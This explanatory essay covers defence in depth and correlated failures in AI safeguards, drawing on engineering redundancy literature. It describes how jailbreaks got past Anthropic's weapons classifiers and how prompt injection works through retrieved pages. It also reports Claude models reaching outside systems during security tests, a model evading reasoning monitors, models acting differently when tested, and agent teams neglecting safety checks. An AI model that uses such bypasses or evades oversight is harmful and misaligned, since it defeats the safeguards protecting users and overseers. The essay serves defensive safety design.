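A forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), argues that a capable attacker can get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. Consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will not stop a government that knows of unpublished software flaws, however many of them a company installs. The company would do better to build one highly secure layer.

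The beta-factor model, which includes a shared cause of failure, supports this argument. In the earlier example with a β of 0.1, ten layers that each missed 10% of bad cases still missed 1% together, so a single layer that misses 0.5% is better than all ten.

Another commenter, zeshen, replies that safety engineers do not see this as a choice. They add a second barrier because even an excellent one may have a hole nobody has found. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, but concedes that an argument for the safety of a single layer may contain a mistake.

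Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer has misjudged the strong layer and it stops nothing. Its expected miss rate is then 0.98 × 0.5% + 2%, or about 2.5%, which is higher than that of the ten weak layers. The choice therefore depends less on the measured miss rate than on how far the developer can trust it. Weak layers can also delay attackers or reveal that an attack is under way, benefits that a joint miss rate does not measure.

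### Guards who rely on other guards

The formulas for joint failure assume that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led experts to call for more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

One reason is that an added component can disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. An extra engine is a useful backup, but it can also explode or start a fire that destroys the aircraft. Suppose each engine fails with probability p, and a fraction c of failures are of this destructive kind. With N engines, the probability of losing the aircraft is:

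1 − (1 − cp)ᴺ + ((1 − c)p)ᴺ

Sagan assumed a 40% chance that a failing engine explodes and brings down the plane. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is far too high for a real engine but makes the effect easy to see, the risk of losing the plane is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. A second engine reduces the risk only if fewer than half of engine failures are explosions of this kind. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for the attackers.

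Sagan's other two reasons arise because people, unlike engines, can know that they have backups. Guards may make less effort if they expect colleagues to cover for them, which Sagan calls social shirking. People may also take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan cites research showing that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away.

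Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the same way. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in the booster rocket, one as a backup for the other. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might affect the main ring. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold then weakened both rings. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on an engineering culture that had come to accept known problems. Both are compatible with Sagan's explanation, since the backup gave the managers a reason to go ahead.

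Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the best reply to Sagan, who showed that extra guards could backfire. There was no public data on how strong the effects were. In one of Sagan's calculations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried multiplying every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their successes are otherwise independent.

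| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% |

The same general argument can support two guards or ten. Bunn adds that larger groups may make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away. A larger force also has enough people to follow a rule that nobody does a critical job alone, which protects against traitors.

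Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thinks that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* supports Sagan on traitors and shirking, but risk-taking alone did not make the extra guards backfire. The simulation relies on assumed effects, so it cannot answer Bunn's objection. Bunn recommends mock attacks, but notes that guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

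### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

AI agents can also leave a problem for someone else to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

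With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others. Developers therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of the model alone.

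In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned part of the work, so the agents were not necessarily being lazy.

The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of that gain is statistically attributable to testing, noticing and fixing.

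| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| One programmer as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The specification seems to have worked instead by making each programmer more cautious. Only combining the two worked reliably across the models, and even that closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

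The failed remedies are more relevant to layered safeguards. Srinivasan and colleagues added reviewers who had to approve each piece of work, had the programmers review one another, and had the manager review everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help either. An extra check added little unless one agent was assigned to look at the whole program and had the power to change it. The OpenAI staff who felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o had no power to stop its release.

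The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

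### Complexity and the systems that manage backups

Extra layers also make a system harder to understand. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody expects (interactive complexity) and trouble in one part spreads quickly to others (tight coupling). Safety devices add parts and interactions. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

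Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option* that a backup needs a component to detect the failure and switch over. That component can fail too, and giving it a backup would require another component to manage the pair. Confidence in backups can also affect training. Airlines considered the loss of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, though the crew restarted them.

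Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but not his pessimism. Besides adding redundancy, engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Perrow's argument is therefore a stronger objection to adding layers to a complicated system than to trying to make it safe.

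### How false alarms weaken other layers

Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms, ownership costs and slower operation as drawbacks of each additional detector. False alarms can also make the people who respond to them less effective.

Suppose a person reviews every request that the automatic layers stop. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests among 100,000, two layers would send the reviewer about 2,090 requests, only 99 of them harmful. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 14 seconds for each. A third layer would raise the total to about 3,070 and cut the time to nine seconds, while adding only one more harmful request. If the reviewer then recognises 85% of the harmful requests instead of 90%, the number that stay blocked falls from 89 to 85, so the third layer makes the system less safe even though it works as intended.

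The drop from 90% to 85% is invented, but people do learn to ignore unreliable warnings. Before an airliner crashed at Kegworth in England in 1989, the pilot shut down the wrong engine. Downer notes that vibration gauges indicated the mistake, but the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. An AI agent that asks for permission before every harmless command could teach its user the same habit. If "yes" is almost always the right answer, the user may stop reading the requests and eventually approve a harmful command.

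False alarms also put pressure on developers to loosen their filters, because wrongly refused users complain at once, while a miss may go unnoticed for months. After a serious incident, the pressure reverses, as when Anthropic accepted more false alarms after Amazon researchers found a way past its classifiers. Ghaffarzadegan cites a model by Weaver and Richardson in which such competing pressures make a detection threshold swing back and forth. A miss rate measured just after an incident may therefore be lower than the actual rate a year later.

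Operators may even switch off a costly layer. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives the example of the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance and flawed design had weakened them, and economic pressure had led operators to shut some down, including refrigeration.

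Developers can limit interruptions by reserving their strictest layers for the worst harms and merely recording less serious alerts. This works only if someone later reads the record.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the experiment on 27 versions of one program, argues that many modern accidents involve parts that all work as designed but interact dangerously. This objection is more basic because it challenges the usual picture of an accident as a chain of failures that another barrier could have broken.

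Dulac and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's legs during the descent produced false signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate landing, so the software turned off the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications. A second computer running the same software would also have turned off the engines too early.

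Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers start with constraints on the whole system, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. For each person or program that controls part of the system, they then examine the information it receives, its model of the system's current state, and how its actions could violate a constraint.

The medical assistant fits this account because every component can meet its own specification while the page about the herbal extract still gets through. A designer who started from the constraint that the assistant must not recommend unsupported treatments would notice that no component is designed to enforce it.

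Defenders of the Swiss cheese model say it was never only about broken parts. Larouzee and Le Coze conclude that it remains relevant because of its systemic foundations and continued use in high-risk industries. Reason's concept of latent conditions easily covers the decisions that weakened the protections at Bhopal. The model can also describe the Mars lander, if we count a design review that overlooked the false signals as a slice with a hole. But that slice is much easier to identify after the accident, and Leveson's method is meant to find it beforehand. Leveson presents the method as an extension of the older approach and notes that scientific comparisons with traditional tools are only beginning, so its practical advantage remains uncertain.

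### When another layer is worth adding

A developer can compare the assembled stack with and without the proposed layer. Let P₀ and P₁ be the joint miss rates before and after adding it, and F₀ and F₁ the shares of harmless inputs that the stack stops. If b is the share of inputs that are bad, the layer is worth adding when:

b(P₀ − P₁)H > (1 − b)(F₁ − F₀)C + K

H is the harm done by a bad input that gets through, C is the harm done by stopping a harmless one, and K is the cost of running the layer on one input. In the example with 100,000 requests, H must be at least about 1,100 times C for the third layer to be worth adding, even if K is zero. If a layer stops nothing new, as with another abuse filter in the medical assistant, no value of H makes it worth adding.

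P₀ and P₁ should come from tests that include the people who will handle the alerts, working at a realistic pace. Where the developer expects attackers, the miss rate on the most successful type of attack matters more than the average. Someone needs the time and authority to act on what the layer finds. Even a layer that passes this test may be a poor use of money if the same sum could strengthen an existing layer or remove the hazard, for example by not letting the assistant order medicines at all.

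## How to build layers that fail differently

A developer can often predict before testing that two safeguards will fail together, because both process the same text or depend on the same component. Chemical and nuclear engineers have written rules for judging this, and most can be adapted to AI systems.

### Three tests for a protective layer

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces the method to papers by several companies and a 1997 workshop, which led to a book in 2001. An analyst estimates how often the accident could begin and multiplies that by each layer's probability of failing when needed. If a reactor overheats once in ten years and two layers each fail one time in ten, the analyst expects one explosion in 1,000 years. Dowell (2010)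 explains in *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* that the result can also show how much more protection the plant needs.

This calculation relies on the product rule, so LOPA gives credit only to safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. According to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, such a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable.

Whether a safeguard counts as an effective layer depends on the accident. The retrieval filter in the medical assistant may count as one against planted instructions, but it does not count as one against the page about the herbal extract.

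*Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a forum guide, explains that an independent layer's performance must not be affected by another layer's failure or by the conditions that caused that failure. The second requirement is hard for AI safeguards to meet because failures often start with a piece of text. A judge that reads the page about the extract is exposed to the same text that misled the model.

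A layer is auditable if someone can confirm that it works. The Petro Solutions, an engineering site, describes audits that test every component from the sensor to the valve, record the layer's condition and note any changes since the last audit. An auditor of an AI filter would check that the filter covers every route to the model, that it receives the whole text, and that its verdict can stop something.

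Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons failed this kind of check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on platforms that outside contractors used. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts its length at eleven months. If a filter is off for a share u of the traffic and misses a share p of bad cases when it is on, its real miss rate is:

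u + (1 − u)p

A filter that misses 1% of the bad cases it checks, but is switched off for 5% of all bad cases, misses about 6% overall. If the setting that switches it off also switches off a second filter, at least 5% of bad cases get past both, however good the filters are.

Engineers often misapply these tests. Primatech describes mistakes in qualifying layers as common, and Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* notes many abuses among what it estimates to be several million analyses.

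### Separation, diversity and a score for β

Besides separating redundant equipment to protect it from fire, nuclear engineers use functional diversity, in which two systems achieve the same end by different means. For example, operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction by inserting control rods or by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons. Engineers also use signal diversity, in which one protection system responds to pressure and another to temperature.

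Each of these has a counterpart in AI. Giving two filters separate accounts and settings prevents one mistake from switching off both. A limit on purchases functions differently from a filter because it prevents harm without classifying any text. A layer that checks a page's publisher uses a different signal from one that checks its content.

The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 includes a questionnaire for estimating β, the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause. Engineers score a system on factors such as separation, diversity, operating experience, staff training and protection from heat or damp. For sensors and valves, the total score gives a β of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%.

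An AI developer could ask similar questions about any two safeguards:

- Do they come from the same base model, or did the same model label their training examples?
- Do they enforce the same written policy?
- Do both read the suspicious text?
- Can one setting, password or supplier disable both?
- Did the same people choose the tests for both?

The standard's table cannot turn the answers into a β for language models. Its highest value for sensors is 10%, while the two judges in Yang's study had a β of about 46%. The questions are more useful for deciding which pairs to test first. Ee and colleagues suggest other ways to find gaps, such as listing safeguards by the stage of development at which they act. A developer who did this might find that every layer acts only after the model has read the bad text.

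### Choosing what a layer reads

The table compares six layers that a developer might put around a language model that answers questions.

| Layer | What it uses | What it may share with the model | A typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model as judge | the answer and its sources | training data and misconceptions | a false claim that sounds right |
| Fixed rules | exact words or commands | very little | a case its author did not foresee |
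| Trust by source | the publisher or sender | very little | an error on a trusted site |
| Activation probe | the model's internal activity | the model's own understanding | harm that the model does not recognise |
| Permission limit | the type of action | configuration | harm through a permitted action |
| Human reviewer | whatever the system shows | the model's summary | a case reviewed in a hurry |

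Persuasive writing has no effect on a fixed rule, and in Yang's study, adding the rules to a judge helped more than adding a second judge.

Judging pages by their source would block the page about the extract, however reasonable it sounds. The assistant could take treatment advice only from regulators, hospitals and medical societies, and use other pages for less important details. Software should label the source based on the web address or the sender's account. If the model has to guess the source from a text's style, a false claim can gain trust by looking official, as fabricated advice in hospital notes did in the Mount Sinai study.

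Source labels also help against planted instructions. One model can plan the work from the user's request alone, while a second model without access to tools reads the web pages and returns only the facts the first one needs. A planted instruction then reaches a model that cannot act on it, though a false fact can still pass to the first model.

### Probes and external classifiers

Some of the best evidence on combining different safeguards comes from Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past both. An attacker could make the prompt look harmless by scattering a forbidden question across computer code, and make the answer look harmless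 by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. The two classifiers read different texts, but neither text contained enough to reveal the harm.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the pair. The rate fell by about half, but both counts of weaknesses are small. If the two systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

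They then added a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses calculations the protected model has already made. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe combined with a small external classifier let through fewer attacks than that classifier combined with a second external one. The probe's ranking of which exchanges looked most dangerous was also less similar to the first classifier's ranking than the second classifier's was, as measured by rank correlation.

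This supports pairing a probe with an external classifier, but it is indirect evidence about joint misses, because a rank correlation covers all the scores rather than only the misses, as φ does. The researchers also used the same exchanges to choose the best weights for combining the scores and to make the comparison, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

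The pair still shares some causes of failure. Another Anthropic classifier labelled the probe's training examples, which came from the same collection as the external classifiers' examples. If that collection left out a type of attack, the probe and the external classifiers might all miss it.

Pairing two probes in the same model looks less promising. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, probes at two depths of Vicuna had the highest correlation of any pair, though it was barely above the baseline for the unprotected model. The early probe was also better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text than at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text, so it may have learned partly to recognise a prompt's source.

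### Stacks and cascades

Anthropic's final design is a cascade. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the external classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of both scores. If the probe fails to pass on a harmful exchange, the classifier never processes it.

Unlike in a stack, harm gets through a cascade if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of bad cases and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade's miss rate is:

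m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

If each stage misses 10% of bad cases, the cascade misses 19%. Two independent layers with the same miss rates would miss only 1% if either could block a case by itself. The first stage of a cascade therefore has to be very sensitive. In a month of ordinary traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, roughly 110 for every one that the whole system flagged for refusal.

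The cascade needed about a fortieth of the extra computation used by the single classifier that reads whole exchanges, and it flagged only 0.05% of the traffic. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. A cascade can be a very good single layer, but a developer should not count its two stages as two layers.

### Limits on actions

A limit on what a system can do works even when a text has fooled every component that reads it. If an assistant has no access to a payment system, instructions on a web page cannot make it buy anything. Where blocking an action completely would make the product useless, the developer can make the action reversible. An agent can save an email as a draft, move files to a folder from which the user can restore them, or place an order that the shop holds for a day. A delay helps only if someone checks the action before the delay ends.

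Limits can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The same mistake removed the isolation and made the instructions false, so a model that believed them had reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

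ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of its sandboxes and now thinks it should not have depended on one layer. The company has added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or reach the internet. When it detects one, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and asks unreleased models to try to break out. The sandbox limits what a model can reach, while the classifier checks what the model tries to do, so a configuration mistake need not defeat both.

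### Reviewers with enough time

A human reviewer can be a strong layer if the system sends them few enough cases. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and a careful review takes five minutes. A filter that flags 0.05% of exchanges creates about 42 hours of review a day, enough work for six people. If the filter flagged 0.38%, the share of traffic an earlier Anthropic system refused, the service would need about 45 reviewers.

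Reviewers also need information that the model has not filtered. A pharmacist who reads only the assistant's summary may never learn that its advice is based on one advertisement. If the pharmacist sees the patient's list of medicines and the proposed product first, they can form an opinion before reading the assistant's.

### Redesigning the medical assistant

The developer of the medical assistant can start, as in LOPA, with one accident in which a false claim on a retrieved page leads the woman to replace her warfarin with the herbal extract. The developer can then list the layers and estimate what share of such false claims each would miss. The numbers in this example are invented.

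| Existing layer | What it looks for | False treatment claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval filter | planted instructions and abuse | nearly all |
| Answering model | a good answer to the question | 20% |
| Output filter | openly harmful text | nearly all |
| Judge | claims that no retrieved page supports | nearly all |
| Check on actions | unauthorised orders | nearly all |

Only the model is effective against false treatment claims, so the five layers together miss about 20% of them. Training such as RW-Steering might lower the model's miss rate, and having the retrieval filter read long pages in pieces would help against diluted abuse. Neither change would add a second effective layer against false claims.

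Suppose the developer first gives the judge a new task, deciding whether the medical claims in the answer are true, and it misses 20% of the false ones. The judge and the model are both language models, learned from similar text and read the same misleading page. A β of 0.4 is therefore reasonable, slightly below the figure for Yang's two judges. The beta-factor model gives:

P = 0.4 × 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.2)² = 0.08 + 0.0144 = 9.4%

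The developer then replaces the judge with a component that finds each treatment recommended in the draft answer and looks it up in a list of approved treatments. This component never reads the web pages. It is less accurate than the judge and misses 25% of false claims, for example when a product has an unusual name. But it shares little with the model, so the developer sets β at 0.05.

Because the two miss rates now differ, the shared part is 5% of the smaller one, or 1%. That leaves 19% for the model's own misses and 24% for the lookup's:

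P = 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.24 = 5.6%

The weaker component lowers the joint miss rate by about 40%. This result depends on the guess about β, but the lookup is the better choice as long as β is below about 0.36. If the lookup failed independently of both language models, keeping the judge as a third layer would lower the joint miss rate to about 2.4%, but would also add the judge's false alarms.

Next, the developer adds trust by source, which removes 90% of the pages with false treatment claims. Multiplying 5.6% by 0.1 would give a joint miss rate of 0.56%, but the remaining false claims come from respected sites and are probably harder for the model to reject. If the model misses 50% of them and the lookup still independently misses 25%, the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1.25%. That is more than twice the first estimate, but still well below 5.6%.

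Finally, the developer takes away the assistant's power to buy medicines. It can put a product in a basket, and a pharmacist has to approve the order. Suppose a configuration mistake bypasses this limit in 1% of cases, and the pharmacist misses 10% of the wrong orders. The share of false claims that lead to a wrong order is then:

0.0125 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.14%

If the pharmacist consults the same list of treatments as the lookup, an error in the list could cause both to fail. A pharmacist who missed half of the orders that reached the basket would raise the joint miss rate to 0.63%. The pharmacist should therefore check the patient's records and a separate reference. The limit also doesn't stop the woman from reading the answer and buying the extract elsewhere, and the joint miss rate for that outcome is still 1.25%.

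The lookup will sometimes flag a sound treatment that is missing from its list. The assistant could then add a note that it found no approval for the product, which does less harm than withholding the whole answer.

### Testing the new stack

The developer can replace these guesses with measurements by running the same test cases through each text-reading layer separately and then through the full stack.

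The test should present each false page in several contexts, such as alone, at different positions among nineteen sound pages, and alongside other pages that repeat its claim. A matching set of harmless cases should include pages that mention the extract to warn against it.

The test also has to include enough false claims to tell the pairs apart. With 200, the expected number of joint misses is about 19 for the model and the judge and 11 for the model and the lookup, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 1,000, the expected numbers are 94 and 56, which would usually be far enough apart.

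Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises Anthropic's published advice on such tests. Anthropic recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones, testing long conversations, reporting statistical uncertainty and checking AI graders against human experts.

One way to test a search for problems is to check whether it finds failures that are already known. Anthropic's first search for the security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. A later search covered roughly 481 million. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search with only a half chance of catching each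 incident would still find all four one time in sixteen.

### Retesting after an update

A new version of the model can change the joint miss rate even if the developer changes no other layer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for two recent models. OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting what they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so an unchanged monitor can become less effective.

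Probes depend even more directly on the model, because they read its internal activity. A developer who replaces the model should expect to train and test a new probe. The shared test is also worth repeating when the search index, the written policy or a supplier's filter changes.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests that the company repeats on each new model, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests make it easy to spot a decline on known problems, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what evaluators wanted respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. These tests were therefore too pessimistic, although models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use.

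### Arguing that a stack is safe

To argue convincingly for a stack of safeguards, a developer would name the accident it is meant to prevent, list what the layers have in common, and report how often all the layers miss the same case, with the uncertainty in that estimate. The developer would also report the result for the most successful type of attack, show that each layer was switched on, and state which changes require a new test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could clearly verify or refute.

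The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would limit the harm to some extent. The claims work somewhat like layers, since a catastrophe would probably require several of them to be wrong, but they can share a cause of failure. If a model recognises when it is being tested, the evidence about both its capabilities and its intentions could make it look safer than it is. Anthropic lists such awareness among the limitations of its argument.

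Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

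This is a worrying basis for safety because more capable models would weaken the main reason for confidence, and the other layers might not be strong enough to replace it.

The review was a limited check because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic provided extensive additional non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

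Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It still disagreed with Anthropic on important points in both reviews. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer who finds a serious fault but cannot delay a release depends on the company to act.

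### What European law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) gives regulators some authority over these safeguards. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. It also requires suitable protection against attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and stop the system. These rules may cover software sold as a medical device but not a general assistant that happens to answer a question about warfarin.

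Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including adversarial testing and reducing systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how they can comply. Following it means using safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and, in many cases, bringing in outside evaluators.

Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum joint miss rate or defines when redundant safeguards count as independent. A developer could plausibly present two filters built on the same model as technical redundancy. A regulator would have to ask for both filters' results on the same test cases to see how much the second filter adds.
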